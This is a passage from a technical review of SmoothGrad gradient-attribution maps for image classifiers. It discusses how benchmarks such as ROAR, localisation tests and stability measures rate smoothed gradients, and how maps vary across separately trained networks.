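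The two Food-101 columns suggest why SmoothGrad did so badly. The benchmark ranked pixels by their signed derivative, so the most negative derivatives came last. Removing the top 90 per cent leaves those pixels, and networks trained on them reached 83.1 per cent. Networks trained only on the most positive tenth reached 83.3 per cent, and those trained on a random tenth about 68 per cent. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking contain much more information about the class than random pixels do. A strongly negative derivative also marks an important pixel, but a signed ranking puts that pixel last.

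The sign cannot explain the squared version's whole lead, because when Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient without averaging, the ranking was only slightly better than random. Sampling error is not a good explanation for SmoothGrad's result either, because SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, and even a very noisy average should behave much like a single gradient. An average of 15 samples can be that noisy. If the standard deviation of a derivative is ten times its mean, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the exact smoothed gradient.

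### Blurry masks and retraining

Later work found that ROAR favours maps whose high values form connected patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps across neighbouring pixels without using the network or the image. This blur, unlike SmoothGrad, cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons on three image datasets. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such side effects, showed the same pattern.

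A map can lose all information about the network and still get a better ROAR score, as an example with two pixels shows. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of pixel 1. Suppose the maps rank pixel 1 first for half of the networks and pixel 2 first for the other half. Removing the top pixel then leaves the label readable in half of the cases. If we replace every map with one that always ranks pixel 1 first, the retrained classifier can only guess, so the ROAR score is perfect even though the map no longer depends on the network.

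A network can often fill in scattered missing pixels in a photograph from their neighbours, but not a large hole. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and measured an accuracy of 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. Across attribution methods, the patchiness of the removed area accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect for a different attribution method, whose ROAR results improved after its maps were smoothed.

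This probably explains part of the gap in the 2018 results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Patches that cover the object should also lower the accuracy because they remove information about the class, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the patches' shape from the effect of their position.

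### Localisation and stability

Localisation tests measure how much of the attribution falls on the object in the image. They are valid only if the network uses nothing but the object. Networks also use context, such as the water around a boat, and a map that correctly shows this gets a lower score.

Mosaics of several photographs remove the need for object outlines, but the underlying problem remains. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a mosaic contains two breeds of dog, and the score for one breed also responds to features of the other dog, so attribution on the second dog may be correct. In their stricter test, DiFull, the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output. One photograph's score therefore cannot depend on the others, and any attribution on them must be wrong.

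However, DiFull cannot distinguish the plain gradient from the smoothed one. If a pixel has no connection to an output, its derivative is zero for every noisy copy, so the average is zero too. The factorised estimate is also zero, because no path leads from that pixel to the output.

Stability tests, such as the sensitivity measure used in the NoiseGrad and SoftPullback comparisons, give better scores to any method that blurs the map. They are still useful for ruling out maps that depend on invisible details of the input, as long as another test checks that the map depends on the network.

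### The comparison of 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives several attribution methods from a two-player game on the network, compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad used 50 samples and a noise level of 20 per cent of the pixel range. The test set had 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines, 200 of which served for the sensitivity test. LRP-γ, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, gives a sense of what other methods achieve:

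| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object (higher is better) | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Share of images whose top pixel is on the object (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Pixel removal without retraining, first 20% (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 | 6.64 |
| Largest change in the map under small input changes (lower is better) | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
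| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all eight quality measures in the study, including the four shown here, and the two methods' 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap on any of them. But LRP-γ beat SmoothGrad on all eight and was 14 times faster. Each method's settings were chosen by localisation performance on 50 other images, which helps SmoothGrad in the localisation tests because the plain gradient has no settings to choose.

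These results conflict with those of Hooker and colleagues less directly than it seems. The 2026 pixel-removal test did not involve retraining the network, and without retraining even the plain gradient had looked effective in 2018. The sign of the derivative also matters less for localisation. A pixel on the object with a strongly negative derivative does not count as attribution in the wrong place, whereas in ROAR it stays in the image and reveals the class. The two studies also used different networks, data and numbers of samples, and neither varied these one at a time.

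A method's ranking can depend on the test, even within a single study. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compared SmoothGrad with five methods that follow a path from a black image to the input. SmoothGrad came last on all six networks in an insertion test, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. It came second on five of the six for overlap with the object's outline. The difference may partly arise because the methods measure different things. The path methods divide the change in score from the black image to the input among the pixels, which resembles the insertion test's gradual reveal, while SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to changes around the complete image.

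None of these tests involves people. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer averaged maps because they look less noisy, but that does not necessarily make the maps informative. A direct test would measure whether people who see the map predict the network's response to a changed image better than people who do not.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing methods explain a smoother stand-in for the network. For SmoothGrad, this stand-in is the smoothed function $f_\sigma$. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the network and of the stand-in, added up over the data:

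$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f_\sigma(x)\rVert^2\,dx .$$

For one input, this is the part of the squared distance that more samples do not reduce.

Most methods have no explicit stand-in, so Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate the gap by comparing how fine-grained the maps are. They calculate each map's average spatial frequency, which is high if neighbouring pixels have very different values, and take the difference from the plain gradient's. For a convolutional ReLU network trained on ten ImageNet classes, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. When they trained the same kind of network with a smooth activation function, its plain gradient already had a frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed this by only 0.005.

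Training a smoother network can therefore give a clean map with no gap. This works only for someone who can choose which network to use, because the map explains the new network and not the old one.

The frequency measure can miss large differences, though. Shifting a map from one object to another leaves its frequencies unchanged, so the measured gap would be zero even though the map now highlights the wrong object. For ViT-B/16, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.001. On the same architecture, though possibly at a different noise level, *Playing the Network Backward* found that SmoothGrad nearly doubled how often the top pixel lay on the object.

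### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe a similar trade-off for the noise level between stability and faithfulness. They call a map stable if it changes little when the network is trained on different data, and faithful if it stays close to the plain gradient. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each pair of maps. For the plain gradient, the overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) was 0.06, or roughly 57 shared pixels out of 500. Smoothing with 15 per cent noise and 100 samples raised it to 0.12, or roughly 109 pixels. The distance from the plain gradient grew steadily with the noise level.

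The paper's theorems support the direction of both effects but not their size. The upper bound on instability falls as $\sigma^{-1/(1+a)}$, where $a$ is a positive number that depends on the training process. This is slower than the $1/\sigma$ in the paper's introduction. The bound also applies to the absolute distance between maps, which can shrink just because the maps shrink. The upper bound on the loss of fidelity is proportional to $\sigma$, which cannot hold for ReLU networks in general. If the input of a ReLU unit is just above zero, its gradient is 1 and its smoothed gradient is about 0.5, even for very weak noise.

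Ye and Farnia conclude that the right balance between fidelity and stability depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a particular network misclassified an image needs fidelity, since the network's quirks may be the cause. A researcher using a classifier to learn which features of a scan indicate a disease needs stability, because a pattern that disappears with different training data is weak evidence about the disease.

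### Is the gradient at one point the right standard?

The explanation gap and the fidelity measure both treat the plain gradient as the correct description of the network. That gradient is exact for infinitely small changes to the input, but it may poorly predict the effect of any change large enough to matter. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* argues that ordinary training does nothing to keep input gradients regular.

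In the two-pixel network from the first section, the derivative for pixel 1 at $(0.6, 0.3)$ is 2, and the smoothed derivative with $\sigma=0.1$ is 1.25. If pixel 1 rises by 0.05, the score rises by 0.10, exactly as the plain gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts 0.06. If pixel 1 rises by 0.3, the second unit becomes active and the score does not change. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.60, and the smoothed gradient is closer but still wrong, with a predicted rise of 0.38.

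The smoothed gradient explains a stand-in for the network, but it is also the slope of the best linear fit to the original network's outputs under the noise, as the comparison with C-LIME showed. This is consistent with Torop and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad predicts the outputs around an input much better than the plain gradient does.

The best linear fit can still be a poor one. For the pixel whose derivative is either 11 or −9, the average of 1 is far from both values. Showing the variance next to the average would reveal such cases. Users may also want to see the irregularities that smoothing removes. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and a smoothed map could hide this from someone checking how easily tiny input changes cause errors.

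No single map is correct for all purposes. The plain gradient describes how the network responds to infinitely small changes in the input, while the smoothed gradient describes its response to changes roughly the size of the noise. A user should choose $\sigma$ based on the size of the changes they care about, not on how clean the map looks.

### Differences between separately trained networks

Even an exact smoothed gradient describes only one network. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on the same ten ImageNet classes, starting from different random weights, and all reached 87 to 89 per cent accuracy. For each image, the researchers divided the length of the average map by the total standard deviation across networks. A ratio below 1 means the networks' maps differ more than they agree.

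The average ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.68 when Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients. Across three architectures and two datasets, SmoothGrad's ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. It was slightly better than Integrated Gradients alone on the small CIFAR-10 images but no better on the larger photographs, and no ratio reached 1. The SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per dataset, so the small differences are uncertain.

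This fits the results of Ye and Farnia, where smoothing doubled the overlap between two networks' top pixels but still left most of them different. Input noise averages one network's gradients over inputs near an image, but not over the different solutions that training can reach.

As a remedy, Woerl and colleagues average the maps of many networks. Averaging over 30 networks multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, which raises it from 0.59 to about 3.2 for the plain gradient. If the deviations of separate networks are independent, the earlier formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.26 between the maps of two single networks and 0.91 between two averages over 30 networks each.

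Smoothing and averaging over networks can be combined. With $M$ networks and $n$ noisy copies for each, the variance of the combined map is

$$\frac BM+\frac{V}{Mn},$$

where $B$ is the variance between the exact smoothed gradients of different networks. More noisy copies, or a better estimator, reduce only the second term. If 30 trained networks are available, a few noisy copies per network may be enough, because the sampling errors also average out across networks. The main cost is training the networks.

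Again, differences between networks count as error for some purposes but not for others. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, in which case accurate maps of them should differ. An average over 30 networks can show what such networks tend to learn from the data, but it may not describe the one network that a company uses.

### What a lower estimation error can and cannot buy

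A lower estimation error makes SmoothGrad maps reproducible. When a user compares maps for two images, two classes or two noise levels, the differences come from the network if the estimates are accurate, but may be mostly random if each map uses only tens of samples.

Accurate estimates also make benchmark results easier to interpret. One can repeat a benchmark with increasing numbers of samples until the score stops changing. A better estimator will not fix any weakness that remains, because it comes from the smoothed gradient itself, the noise level, the way of ranking pixels or the benchmark. Hooker and colleagues' result for 15 samples would be more informative alongside results for larger numbers of samples.

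A more accurate estimate can lower a benchmark score. If a test gives higher scores to blurry or stable maps, an estimate whose bias blurs the map could score higher than the exact smoothed gradient. A study of a fast method such as SmoothDiff should therefore report both the benchmark score and the estimate's distance from a SmoothGrad average over very many samples.
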